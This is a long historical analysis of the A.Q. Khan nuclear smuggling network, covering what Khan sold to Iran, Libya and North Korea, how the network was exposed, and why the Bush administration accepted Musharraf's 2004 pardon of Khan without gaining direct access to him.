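# How the United States handled the A.Q. Khan nuclear network after its exposure in 2004

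## What was the Khan network, and how was it exposed?

Abdul Qadeer Khan was the Pakistani metallurgist who led his country's uranium enrichment programme, which made the explosive material for its first nuclear weapons. From the 1980s until 2003 he also sold enrichment technology abroad through a group of scientists, traders and firms in several countries, known as the Khan network. He supplied Iran, Libya and, according to the United States, North Korea. He confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. The United States, which was relying on Musharraf in its campaign against al-Qaeda, did not object.

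Washington's treatment of Pakistan after the network was exposed is hard to understand without knowing roughly what Khan sold and how much of the trade American intelligence had already watched.

### Enrichment and the rules around it

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers want around 90 per cent. The same equipment can produce both. Because most of the separation work goes into the first few per cent, a state with a working fuel plant has already done much of what a bomb requires.

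Pakistan used gas centrifuges. Kerr and Nikitin (2016) explain in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* that these machines spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to increase the concentration of uranium-235. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall of the spinning cylinder, or rotor, and the gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, in which each stage feeds its product to the next. Pakistan's older design is the P-1, and its later P-2 is more efficient.

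Centrifuges also make a weapons program easier to hide. Plutonium, the other bomb material, comes from reactors and reprocessing plants, whose shapes and connections to water and power are often visible in satellite images. Squassoni (2003) told the US Congress in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that a centrifuge plant can be small, emits little and needs only modest amounts of electricity.

The main legal barrier to the spread of such plants was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The five states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them, and the remaining members promised not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that members do not turn civilian material into weapons. The treaty permits enrichment if the state declares it. Exporting countries set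 common rules for nuclear trade through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the NSG, so neither set of rules bound its exports. Iran and Libya had both joined the treaty and had to report what they bought.

### From buying to selling

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, reportedly asked him to run an enrichment project. Khan went home in 1976 with secret plans for a Dutch-designed centrifuge, according to a 2005 Congressional Research Service report, *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but the verdict was later overturned on a technicality.

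Pakistan had too little industry to build the machines from the plans, so Khan recruited middlemen, most of them European, to buy the parts. Some had known him since his years in the Netherlands, according to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which draws heavily on the questioning of one of these middlemen. Some suppliers apparently guessed what the parts were for, but others did not, since similar components are used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment. Khan later said that Pakistan began enriching uranium in 1978 and produced highly enriched uranium in 1983. By 1987, his laboratory at Kahuta, Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), could supply about one bomb a year, according to an American estimate that Kerr and Nikitin cite.

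Khan began selling almost as soon as Pakistan's programme worked. In January 1984 he met a senior Libyan official and offered him centrifuge technology, and talks with Iran about centrifuge designs followed in about 1984 or 1985. Khan said that Pakistan stopped making its first-generation centrifuge in 1983 and moved to a more advanced one. If that is right, the older machines were becoming surplus just as he went looking for customers, which may explain why Iran later received used ones. Pakistan's suppliers could also supply the new buyers.

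### What the customers received

Libya's purchases are the best documented because Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and opened its sites to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) calls the centrifuges Libya bought L-1 and L-2. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that agency experts found the centrifuge drawings resembled early European designs and shared features with the P-1 and P-2.

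The agency was careful not to overstate its confidence in Libya's account. It judged Libya's statements about the large L-2 order "consistent" with its own findings. Libya had left the contacts of 1984 to 1991 out of its 2003 timeline, and it supplied details only after members of the network told the agency about them in 2007. For the 1991 deal, the agency used the weaker phrase "not inconsistent", meaning it had too little evidence to confirm Libya's account and no credible evidence against it.

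Iran dealt with the network from the late 1980s to at least the mid-1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors there had found designs, components and a few fully assembled P-2 centrifuges, Reuters reported in early 2004 in *LIBYA*.

The evidence that the network supplied North Korea comes from American intelligence and press reports, not from inspections. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea had started a centrifuge programme in 2000 and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, President Bush (2004) said that the network had given North Korea designs for both the older and the newer centrifuges. Pakistan and North Korea were still denying any nuclear trade in 2005. American officials knew that Khan had travelled to North Korea about a dozen times, but the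 trips alone prove little, because KRL also worked on missiles, which Pakistan was buying from North Korea. One popular theory held that Pakistan had paid for the missiles with enrichment technology, but Musharraf said it had paid in money. The State Department wrote to Congress in 2003 that the facts about a possible nuclear transfer did not warrant sanctions.

| Buyer | When | What it received | State of the evidence |
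|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Late 1980s to at least the mid-1990s | Centrifuge designs and parts, including the P-2 design | Supply well supported; dates approximate (Congressional Research Service) |
| Iran | 1994–95 | Two containers of used centrifuges, for about $3 million | One middleman's account (Malaysian Police) |
| Libya | January 1991 | L-1 design documents and some components, no complete machines | Libya's statement, only partly documented (IAEA) |
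| Libya | 1997 | 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Reported by the IAEA |
| Libya | September 2000 and February 2001 | Two L-2 centrifuges; about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Deliveries established; origin of the gas unconfirmed in 2008 (IAEA) |
| Libya | Order placed after September 2000; parts in quantity from December 2002 | 5,000 L-2 centrifuges, later raised to 10,000; no rotating parts arrived | Network's role confirmed (IAEA) |
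| Libya | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon | Inspectors hold the documents; the IAEA traced a likely origin without naming it |
| North Korea | 1997–2000 | P-1 components | **Disputed**: a Pakistani official's reported account (Congressional Research Service) |
| North Korea | Uncertain | A design package for rotors, or 2,000 to 3,000 finished rotors | **Disputed**: press reports conflict (Squassoni) |

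Inspectors who sampled Libya's three cylinders of uranium gas found natural uranium in two and depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, in the third. Some early accounts, including one by the Malaysian police, had wrongly described the gas as enriched. Libya also could not have run its L-2 centrifuges, because the rotors never arrived. The bomb documents worried the IAEA more. Press reports said they included Chinese text and instructions for a 1960s device, which suggested a design that China had long been rumoured to have given Pakistan. The agency also found that members of the network held weapon-related information in electronic form, so it remained unclear who else had copies after Libya's was removed.

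### Tahir, Dubai and the factory in Malaysia

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, was the middleman who talked to the Malaysian police. He took over his family's company, SMB, after his father died in 1985, and met Khan while winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. Bush described him as the network's chief financial officer, money launderer and shipping agent, and said he used a computer business as a front.

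Equipment passed through Dubai on its way from the makers to the buyers. Tahir said he sent the two containers of used centrifuges from there to Iran, and that the Iranians paid in cash, which was taken in two briefcases to an apartment Khan used on his visits. After the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, much of the equipment from Libya's 1991 order stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of the equipment stored there.

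Surplus stock could not fill Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges. Tahir placed part of the work with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, Malaysia, and told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. The invoices in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* list a thick tube of the kind that SCOPE machined into two P-2 outer casings. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent 14 types of component to Dubai in four shipments, under an order worth about 13 million Malaysian ringgit.

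Tahir had placed Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, at SCOPE as a consultant. Staff told the police that Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the technical files from the computer. He reportedly took the hard disc when he left in October 2003. The police accepted that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making, and Malaysian nuclear experts could not positively identify the parts as centrifuge components from photographs.

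Bush called Khan the network's director and Tahir his deputy, but the Malaysian police described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy and no head. Malaysia had reasons to play the matter down, since the prime minister's son held a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). The IAEA's account of the centrifuge trade partly supports both versions. According to the agency, the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing to firms elsewhere. It listed 13 countries through which components and equipment had come, including Germany, Switzerland, Japan and South Africa.

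### American policy towards Pakistan before 2004

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress barred most aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology or kept nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. President Jimmy Carter applied the law to Pakistan in April 1979, when its secret enrichment programme came to light. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly told him that "our security policy cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". In 1981 Congress let the president waive the ban for six years, and it funded $3.2 billion in economic and military aid to Pakistan over the same period.

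Pakistan continued to enrich uranium. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 made aid depend on a yearly presidential certification that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed increasingly guarded certifications until 1990, when Bush told Congress he could no longer do so. Most economic aid and all military aid stopped. Pakistani commentators noted that this came a year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 brought further sanctions, most of which Congress soon allowed the president to waive, but Musharraf's 1999 coup and Pakistan's debt arrears kept most aid blocked. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the president waive the remaining restrictions. A November 2003 law extended that power through fiscal year 2004, according to a chronology written for Congress (Kronstadt, *Pakistan*,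 2004). By then, shortly before Khan's case became public, the administration had planned a new five-year, $3 billion aid package.

### How the network came to light

In 2000, American officials reportedly told Pakistan of their suspicions about KRL scientists, including possible nuclear transfers to North Korea. Pakistan said it investigated. In March 2001, Musharraf removed Khan from KRL, praised him at a formal dinner and made him an adviser with cabinet rank who could still travel abroad. A few months later, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said publicly that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency might be spreading technology. Another American official then said the concern was limited to missiles.

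Evidence of the network emerged from several sources at nearly the same time in the autumn of 2003. American and British intelligence had tracked centrifuge parts from the SCOPE factory in Malaysia to Dubai and onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship, and a search at the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October found five containers of parts that the manifest listed as used machinery. The SCOPE parts on the Malaysian police's list total 25,442, including 2,208 casings, enough for roughly a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered if each took one.

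That same month Armitage and a colleague reportedly met Musharraf in Islamabad and showed him evidence against Khan and several other scientists. A Pakistani official said the record of Khan's movements was so detailed that someone might have planted a tracking device on him. On 10 November officers of the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, took the matter to Malaysia.

The IAEA was meanwhile pressing Iran to say where its centrifuges came from. Inspectors had detected highly enriched uranium, and Iran said the traces had arrived on imported equipment, a claim it could support only by naming the suppliers. An IAEA letter about Iran's enrichment facilities reached Islamabad in November, and on the 27th Pakistani authorities detained Mohammed Farooq, a laboratory director at KRL.

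Libya was already talking to Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programmes when the ship was stopped. The two governments confronted Libyan officials with the evidence from the seizure, and on 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up the programmes. It then disclosed what Khan had supplied.

Pakistan's public position changed in stages, according to Kronstadt's chronology. On 22 December 2003, Islamabad first acknowledged that it was investigating whether scientists had passed on nuclear technology on their own initiative. It barred scientists in the weapons programme from leaving the country on 20 January 2004, and three days later Musharraf acknowledged that some appeared to have sold technology abroad. Khan lost his post as adviser on 31 January and reportedly signed a 12-page confession the next day. The text has not been made public, and the Congressional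 Research Service warned that he appeared to have written it under pressure. On television on 4 February, he took full responsibility and said that the government had never authorised what he did.

### What Washington knew, and what it told Musharraf

On the day of the pardon, the CIA's director, George Tenet, said that the United States had identified and penetrated Khan's network years earlier. A week later Bush went further and described how officers had shadowed its members and recorded their conversations. Musharraf, however, said in an interview published on 10 February that Washington had provided no evidence until October 2003, although he had first heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000, according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, replied that the United States had been raising such activities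 with Pakistan for years.

Both men may have been telling the truth. An intelligence service with an informant inside a smuggling ring has good reason to voice general concerns but withhold the details, which can identify the informant. Musharraf complained that the earlier information was too vague to act on.

It is harder to establish how deeply the CIA had penetrated the network. Its unclassified reports to Congress never listed Pakistan among the key suppliers of weapons technology, and they did not name Khan until after his confession. These omissions are weak evidence of ignorance, since the agency would hardly have published the name of someone it was following. Tahir's account is harder to reconcile with deep penetration. He said that the BBC China also carried a Turkish supplier's consignment for Libya, which was not seized, and that two weeks later he sent another load to Libya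 through Dubai. His account is uncorroborated, and the police who passed it on wanted the seizure viewed with scepticism.

If the American claim is true, it is harder to explain why the United States waited to act. The New Republic's *Indefensible* charged that US intelligence had "idly watched" for years while Khan became one of the most dangerous men in the world. The dates lend the charge some support. Libya ordered thousands of L-2 centrifuges after September 2000, received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002, and was getting parts by the end of 2002. All of this followed the first American approach to Pakistan, and most of it followed Khan's removal from KRL. The argument for waiting is that an early arrest would have left the suppliers in business. Bush said that officers used the time to identify the network's experts, agents and financiers, and waiting led to the seizure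 at Taranto.

Musharraf's defence is incomplete, because he suspected Khan enough to remove him from his laboratory in 2001 and did not need American evidence to question the staff of a state laboratory. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2004, citing former senior officers, that Musharraf had tired of Khan's meetings with "suspicious men" in Dubai but did not know the extent of the sales, and that he removed Khan essentially for insubordination. By that account, Musharraf mainly worried that Khan would ruin his chance of getting the remaining American sanctions lifted.

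## Why did Washington accept Musharraf's pardon of Khan?

The Bush administration said publicly that Khan's punishment was Pakistan's business, so long as the sales stopped and Pakistan shared what it learned. It took that position within hours of the pardon and held to it for the rest of 2004. Officials gave some of their reasons openly and others only anonymously. Within a month, a prominent reporter alleged that Washington had traded its silence for help in hunting Osama bin Laden.

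### The terms of the pardon

Musharraf announced on 5 February 2004 that he was pardoning Khan, whom he called "our national hero" while saying he had made mistakes, according to the texts in the Acronym Institute's *'[E]rrors of judgment related to unauthorised proliferation activities'* (2004). He would let IAEA officials come to Pakistan to hear what its investigators had found, but he would not hand over documents or accept an independent or United Nations investigation. The foreign minister, Khursheed Kasuri, said Pakistan would help the agency with Iran but would not let it look into Pakistan's own programme.

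Khan also kept his money. Four days later, Musharraf told the New York Times that this was because Pakistan did not know where the accounts were and the international banking system made them very hard to find (Waldman and Rohde 2004, *Interview With Pakistan President Pervez Musharraf*).

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf late on Friday 6 February. The following Monday he told reporters that Musharraf had described the amnesty as "conditional", according to VOA's *Pakistan Assures Washington* (2004). Pakistan's foreign ministry then confirmed this. Its spokesman, Masood Khan, said the pardon covered the charges made so far, to which A.Q. Khan had confessed, and was "not a blanket pardon", The Washington Times (2004) reported.

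The limit Masood Khan described left Pakistan free to prosecute A.Q. Khan over a sale that came to light later, but it required nothing of him. Powell described a stronger condition. On 26 February he told the Senate Budget Committee that Khan had to make "full and open disclosure" to keep his amnesty, according to Dawn's *'Musharraf kept US abreast of N-issue'* (2004). Two weeks later he said that Pakistan could revoke the amnesty. But on 18 March, after meeting Musharraf in Islamabad, he said that the Pakistanis kept repeating the word "conditional" and that he did not know whether it meant anything, according to the transcript in Outlook India's *'...And A Good Relationship With India'*.

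If the pardon depended on Khan disclosing what he knew, Pakistan could still use the threat of prosecution to make him talk. If it covered only the charges made so far, Musharraf had given up most of that threat one day after Khan's televised confession.

### What the State Department asked for

A few hours after the pardon, reporters asked Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, whether the United States was satisfied with it. Boucher said that sentencing or pardoning Khan was for Pakistan to decide. When pressed, he said he did not think it was "a matter for the United States to sit in judgment on", according to VOA's *US Declines to Pass Judgment on Musharraf's Pardon of Nuclear Scientist* (2004). He also left the investigation to Pakistan, saying that the Pakistanis wanted to conduct it by themselves.

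In return, Boucher asked Pakistan to find the people responsible and stop them for good, through measures that were "comprehensive" and "enduring". He also asked it to share its findings with other countries, because the network reached far beyond Pakistan. He set no deadline for either request and named no penalty for failure. Musharraf had just refused to release documents, so the request for information was already in some difficulty. Boucher replied that he did not know what documents Pakistan had. When a reporter raised the refusal of an outside investigation, he answered, "I don't think I called for that."

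Several reporters asked what other smugglers would conclude from the pardon. One suggested to Boucher that they might expect to apologise, hand over their information and be pardoned. "I don't think it's a precedent for anything else," he said, without explaining why. Another asked whether he expected Malaysia, which was starting its own investigation, to issue pardons too. He said each country would decide on penalties under its own laws. This weakens his answer about precedent, because any government with a popular smuggler could claim the same freedom.

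Boucher did not rule out sanctions or official involvement. When a reporter contrasted Washington's mildness with the immediate sanctions that followed the 1998 nuclear tests, he said any penalty would depend on the facts and on how US law applied to them. In reply to a question that mentioned Musharraf by name, he said he expected the Pakistani investigators to look at who in the government had known of the sales. The same day, a senior American diplomat told reporters that renewed sanctions were possible but would need a complex review and would not come soon.

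Boucher was less convincing about Musharraf's October 2002 promise that Pakistan would not be a source of proliferation. He said the investigation showed that Musharraf was serious about it. But in December 2002, the Malaysian factory working for Khan's network began shipping centrifuge parts for Libya. Those parts did not come from Pakistan, so Musharraf had arguably kept the literal terms of his promise, but Khan's business had continued. When asked whether Washington knew of any Pakistani proliferation since the promise, Boucher said he could not answer.

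### From "broken up" to "brought to justice"

The White House claimed more than the State Department did. By 3 February, before Khan's confession, White House spokesman Scott McClellan had said that the administration valued Musharraf's assurance that Pakistan was not involved. On 5 February he told reporters that the network "is no longer" and that Pakistan had broken it up (Giacomo and Bohan 2004, *US Defends Musharraf on Nuclear Issue*). The same day, Boucher said at the State Department that there was still a network "that needs to be found out".

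Powell took a position between the two. On 6 February, at the United Nations, he called the pardon a matter between a Pakistani citizen and his government but said he would raise it with Musharraf. Arab News' *Powell Concerned Over Qadeer's Pardon* (2004) reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, conceded that the pardon "sounds rather odd" but added that Musharraf had to manage his own national situation. When Powell and Musharraf then spoke by telephone, Powell asked for everything Pakistan learned and said the network had to be "pulled up by its roots". Musharraf said he had the same aim and would share the information.

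By the autumn, the subject had become a lower priority. Bush met Musharraf on 22 September, and the official who briefed reporters afterwards said "That's largely it" before he remembered that the two had discussed Khan. According to the White House (2004) transcript, Bush thanked Pakistan for its cooperation.

Eight days later, in a televised election debate, Bush said that the Khan network had "been brought to justice". CNN pointed out that Khan was living in a villa and that none of his co-conspirators had gone on trial. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, defended the phrase on CNN's Sunday programme, saying that Khan was out of the business he loved most and that his "national humiliation is justice for what he did". In a blog post, *National humiliation*, Barlow (2004) replied that this might suit an appearance on reality television but was a rather inadequate penalty for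 selling nuclear secrets. By October, Rice was arguing that Khan had been punished, whereas in February officials had argued that punishment was for Pakistan to decide.

### The case for accepting the pardon

No official set out the whole reasoning in one place. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Khan was a national hero, so a prosecution would have provoked a serious backlash in Pakistan.
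2. Musharraf was vulnerable, and the United States needed him in power.
3. Information about the network was worth more than Khan's punishment, and a pardon would help to obtain it.
4. Exposure and confinement would end the sales without a trial.

On this reasoning, the United States lost little by letting Pakistan deal with Khan as it chose.

Musharraf's own account supports the claim about Khan's standing. He told Waldman and Rohde that Khan had become a larger-than-life figure and that "one had to pardon him to satisfy the public". Even moving Khan out of his laboratory in 2001 had taken hours of deliberation, he said. But Khan's popularity does not explain leniency toward the other people Pakistan had detained from the laboratory, few of whom the public would have known. David Albright, who headed the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that Musharraf should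 have been more aggressive about bringing some of them to trial. American officials were also inconsistent about Khan's reputation. In December 2004 a senior official told reporters that Pakistanis regarded Khan as a "traitor to Pakistan", according to Dawn's *State Dept report criticizes Dr Khan* (2004), which, if true, would have removed the main reason for sparing him.

Musharraf was vulnerable, having survived two assassination attempts in December 2003. When asked whether Washington feared weakening his hold on power, Boucher would not say so and talked instead about stopping proliferation. But the senior diplomat who spoke anonymously that day said that fear of a political backlash may have influenced the pardon. The Congressional Research Service later reported that some observers thought Washington had little choice but to support Musharraf, whatever his record on proliferation.

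Nobody tested how much pressure Musharraf could stand. After the attacks of September 2001, Armitage drew up a list of "non-negotiable" demands for Pakistan, and the administration briefly debated whether to include A.Q. Khan. Bush's advisers decided that they could push Musharraf no harder, according to a Washington Post account carried by Dawn. Feroz Hassan Khan, then a director in the Pakistani army's Strategic Plans Division, told the Post that a demand for action against the nuclear black market would have had "a positive response". He was speaking with hindsight and would not have had to act on the demand himself, but he was an insider, and his view contradicts the American assumption.

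The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, drew the opposite conclusion from Pakistan's instability. Its analysis of the affair, *Closing Pandora's Box*, argued that Bush's policy concentrated on hostile states and neglected friendly ones with weak controls over their weapons. The association thought terrorists were probably more likely to get such weapons in Pakistan than in Iraq, Iran, Libya or North Korea. On that view, an unstable ally needs closer scrutiny than a stable one, and it was "critically important" for the United States to judge whether Pakistan had dealt with Khan adequately.

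Powell's main argument was the value of Khan's information. He told the Senate committee that the United States was getting a lot from Khan's "openness". At least one listener, the Republican senator Pete Domenici, was not convinced that the administration was doing enough. There were early signs that the information was limited. Four days after the pardon, Musharraf said that he knew nothing about a weapon design going to Libya, although Libya had received one and disclosed it. When Waldman and Rohde suggested that Khan could not have given him a full account, Musharraf replied that "we know a lot", and later in the interview that "from him we have everything".

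Powell acknowledged in March that, as far as he knew, no American had direct access to Khan and that Washington was relying on what Pakistan passed on. Bush was less satisfied in private than his public thanks implied, according to transcripts of his conversations with Vladimir Putin that the National Security Archive (2025) obtained through a lawsuit. In 2005 he told Putin that he kept reminding Musharraf that he wanted to know what Khan and his associates had said. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said of Musharraf, in a transcript quoted in Firstpost's *Junta with nuclear weapons*. Either explanation would have undermined the case Powell had made to the Senate.

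The claim that the sales would stop has the best support, at least for Khan himself. Powell said in March that Khan was secluded at home and that no more centrifuges, designs or components were flowing from his network. But the administration's later statements show that it was premature to claim the whole network was finished. In September its officials were still working to "make sure this network is totally rolled up", and in December Musharraf and Bush were still discussing its remaining elements.

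Musharraf had already removed Khan quietly once, from his laboratory in 2001. Waldman and Rohde asked him why he had waited until October 2003 to investigate Khan fully when he had suspected him for years. He answered that stopping proliferation mattered and "the punishing of the man" did not. But the network had kept supplying Libya for more than two years after the 2001 removal. The position in 2004 was better, because the customers had talked and several governments were pursuing the middlemen. Still, the earlier failure is a reason to doubt that a quiet removal is enough when investigators do not know how large the business is.

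The four claims, if true, would show that Musharraf had to pardon Khan, but not that the United States had to accept the pardon on such easy terms. The Arms Control Association proposed making the administration's planned $3 billion aid package conditional on full American access to Khan and on better export controls and checks on nuclear staff. Musharraf could have met those terms without putting anyone on trial. He might have refused, since he regarded any outside look at the programme as politically dangerous, but Washington would then have known what it could get for its aid. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman, wanted to go further and reimpose the sanctions on aid that the United States had lifted after September 2001. The administration instead asked Congress for $700 million for Pakistan in the next fiscal year, up from $395 million.

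### Would the pardon encourage others?

Albright believed that the pardon could "backfire", because scientists in Pakistan's programme might decide that they had little to lose by selling nuclear secrets. Khan had reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone. He lost his post, his freedom of movement and some of his reputation, but he kept the money and faced no trial.

Boucher could have given a better answer, that few people have the standing that made Khan so hard to prosecute, so an ordinary engineer could not count on the same mercy. But Musharraf's remarks to Waldman and Rohde weaken this defence. He had not decided whether to try anyone else, and he worried that a trial lasting six or eight months would fill the newspapers and keep bringing up Khan's name. Khan's pardon had thus become a reason not to try his subordinates, the people it was most important to deter.

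Musharraf cited two American precedents. He said Robert Oppenheimer had passed atomic technology to Russia in 1954 and lost only his security clearance. Oppenheimer did lose his clearance that year, but Musharraf was wrong about the rest, as no inquiry found that he had given the Soviet Union the bomb. The second precedent was Wen Ho Lee, an American nuclear scientist accused of mishandling secret data. By Musharraf's own account, prosecutors brought 59 charges against Lee and he spent nine months in custody, whereas Khan faced no charges in court.

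The Arms Control Association worried more about what governments would learn. It argued that over 30 years Washington had objected to Pakistan acquiring nuclear technology, then to its having a bomb, then to its testing one, and had eventually tolerated each. It asked whether the United States would now overlook the supply of that technology to others. It also pointed to Yemen, which had recently bought Scud missiles from North Korea. Washington imposed sanctions on the seller but waived them for Yemen, citing its support in the war on terrorism. The association took the two cases as a sign that a government useful against al-Qaeda could expect leniency over weapons. Boucher's answer about precedent did not address this concern, because it was about individual smugglers.

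### Was there a secret bargain?

The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh made the claim of a bargain in "The Deal", a New Yorker article published in early March 2004. He wrote that Washington supported the pardon because Musharraf had agreed to let American troops hunt for bin Laden in north-western Pakistan. He cited unnamed current and former military and intelligence officials. The most explicit, a former senior intelligence official, called it "a quid pro quo" in which American troops would enter Pakistan and Washington would not force Musharraf to deal with Khan.

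Hersh's named sources made a different allegation. Samina Ahmed, who ran the Islamabad office of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told him that "the deal is that Khan doesn't tell what he knows". Under such a deal, Khan would have traded his silence to Musharraf for a pardon, and the United States need not have been involved.

On 1 March, two Pakistani spokesmen denied Hersh's story. Major General Shaukat Sultan, speaking for the military, said that there was no quid pro quo and that Pakistan had pardoned A.Q. Khan in its own national interest. *Pakistan Rejects Report of US Deal on Bin Laden Hunt* (Malik 2004) quotes Masood Khan as saying there was "no secret deal or understanding". These denials carry limited weight, because admitting such a deal would have been dangerous for Musharraf. Hamid Gul, a former head of Pakistan's military intelligence service,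 had told Hersh that the arrival of American troops would be "the breaking point".

Powell's denial was less direct than the headline of Dawn's *Powell denies deal over Khan issue* (2004) suggests. On 9 March, an interviewer asked him why Washington had not been tougher on Pakistan and whether it had ignored Khan's activities. Powell said that Washington had not ignored them, that it had been very firm with Pakistan and that the network was destroyed. In the remarks Dawn reported, he did not mention troops or bin Laden. Nine days later, during the visit to Islamabad, he announced that Pakistan would become a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to obtain surplus American military equipment. When a reporter asked whether this was a reward, Powell replied that it was "not a reward for A.Q. Khan" and that the administration had been working on it for months.

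Musharraf said publicly in January that no foreign troops would search for al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Malik reported in early March that Pakistani and American forces were fighting on their own sides of the border, and Pakistan was sending its own soldiers into the battle that Musharraf described to Powell on 18 March. Hersh, again citing unnamed officials, also reported American cargo flights to Pakistani bases. Those flights would be evidence of preparations for an offensive, but they would not show that Washington had accepted Khan's pardon in exchange for it. The claim of an explicit bargain therefore rests on anonymous testimony, and the large American deployment that Pakistan was supposed to allow in return does not appear in these accounts.

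A looser understanding is harder to rule out. Musharraf knew that Washington wanted his help, and Washington knew that pressing him over Khan might reduce it. An unnamed diplomat in Vienna told Hersh that Musharraf "will be indebted to you". Boucher's mild answers, the new ally status and the larger aid request all fit such an understanding, but they fit ordinary caution towards a useful partner equally well. The administration had also planned the aid before Khan confessed. It had been reluctant to confront Musharraf about Khan since at least September 2001, when Bush's advisers kept Khan off their list of demands, more than two years before the pardon.

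## Why did no American or IAEA official question Khan, and what did that cost?

Pakistan never let an American or IAEA official question Khan in person. The Bush administration said in March 2004 that it had not asked to. It reportedly did ask a year later, when it had already given Pakistan its new status as an ally and the first year of the $3 billion aid package. Washington and the IAEA therefore received only Pakistan's version of what Khan told his interrogators.

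### What Pakistan passed on

Pakistani investigators did all the questioning. According to press accounts collected by the Congressional Research Service, by mid-January 2004 they had questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees, the generals in charge of its security and two former army chiefs. Foreign governments learned the results from Pakistani officials.

At least one of those summaries appears to have been incomplete. On 1 February 2004 Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who administered Pakistan's nuclear weapons, briefed journalists on Khan's confession and reportedly said that Khan had passed technology to Iran from 1989 to 1991. Three weeks later the IAEA reported that Iran had received drawings of the P-2 centrifuge from foreign sources in 1994, and Tahir told the Malaysian police that he had shipped used centrifuges to Iran in 1994–95. Either Khan had concealed the later sales from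 his interrogators or Pakistan had left them out of its account. American or IAEA officials might have found out which if they had been able to question Khan or read the full record of his interrogation.

Pakistan later accepted written questions. Dawn relayed American press reports that the IAEA could send Khan a list and receive his written answers "without tampering". The agency reportedly considered this less useful than direct access but hoped it would help identify the network's manufacturers and middlemen. With written questions, investigators have to decide what to ask before seeing any answers, and they cannot interrupt or produce a shipping invoice that contradicts what they are told. Khan could also take his time and consult the officials guarding him.

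### Did Washington ask for access?

In a May 2005 report, the Congressional Research Service described American policy in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It wrote that the administration appeared "largely to have acquiesced" in Pakistan's refusal to let US intelligence officials see Khan. It also wrote that American officials claimed they had not asked for access or thought it necessary.

The second description rests on testimony that John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave to a House committee on 30 March 2004 (Iran Watch, *House International Relations Committee Hearing*, 2004). Bolton said that Musharraf had pardoned Khan on condition that he stopped proliferating and cooperated fully with Pakistan's own investigation, and Bolton believed that Khan was doing both. If cooperation with Pakistan was all that the pardon required, the United States had no particular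 need to see Khan. But Bolton also said that Khan had been active in Libya, Iran and North Korea "and perhaps elsewhere", and that Washington was still trying to find out exactly what he had done. Nearly two months after Khan's confession, the administration still did not have a definite list of his customers.

Other officials were less satisfied. Armitage told Congress a month later that the administration was "impatient for even greater efforts from President Musharraf". The IAEA had regularly asked Pakistan for help, and on 30 September its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the BBC that "we have not been allowed by Pakistan to talk to the man". Dawn's *IAEA denied access to A.Q. Khan* (2004) reported that this was the first time the agency had admitted being denied access. Also on 30 September, Bush claimed in an election debate that the Khan network had been brought to justice.

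Rice reportedly changed the American position after she became secretary of state. She visited Pakistan in March 2005 and asked for direct access so that American intelligence could question Khan about his work for Iran, but she was allowed only to submit a list of questions. This account comes from The Daily Star's *Pakistan refuses US access to AQ Khan* (2005), which carried an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Times story, so it is at least third-hand.

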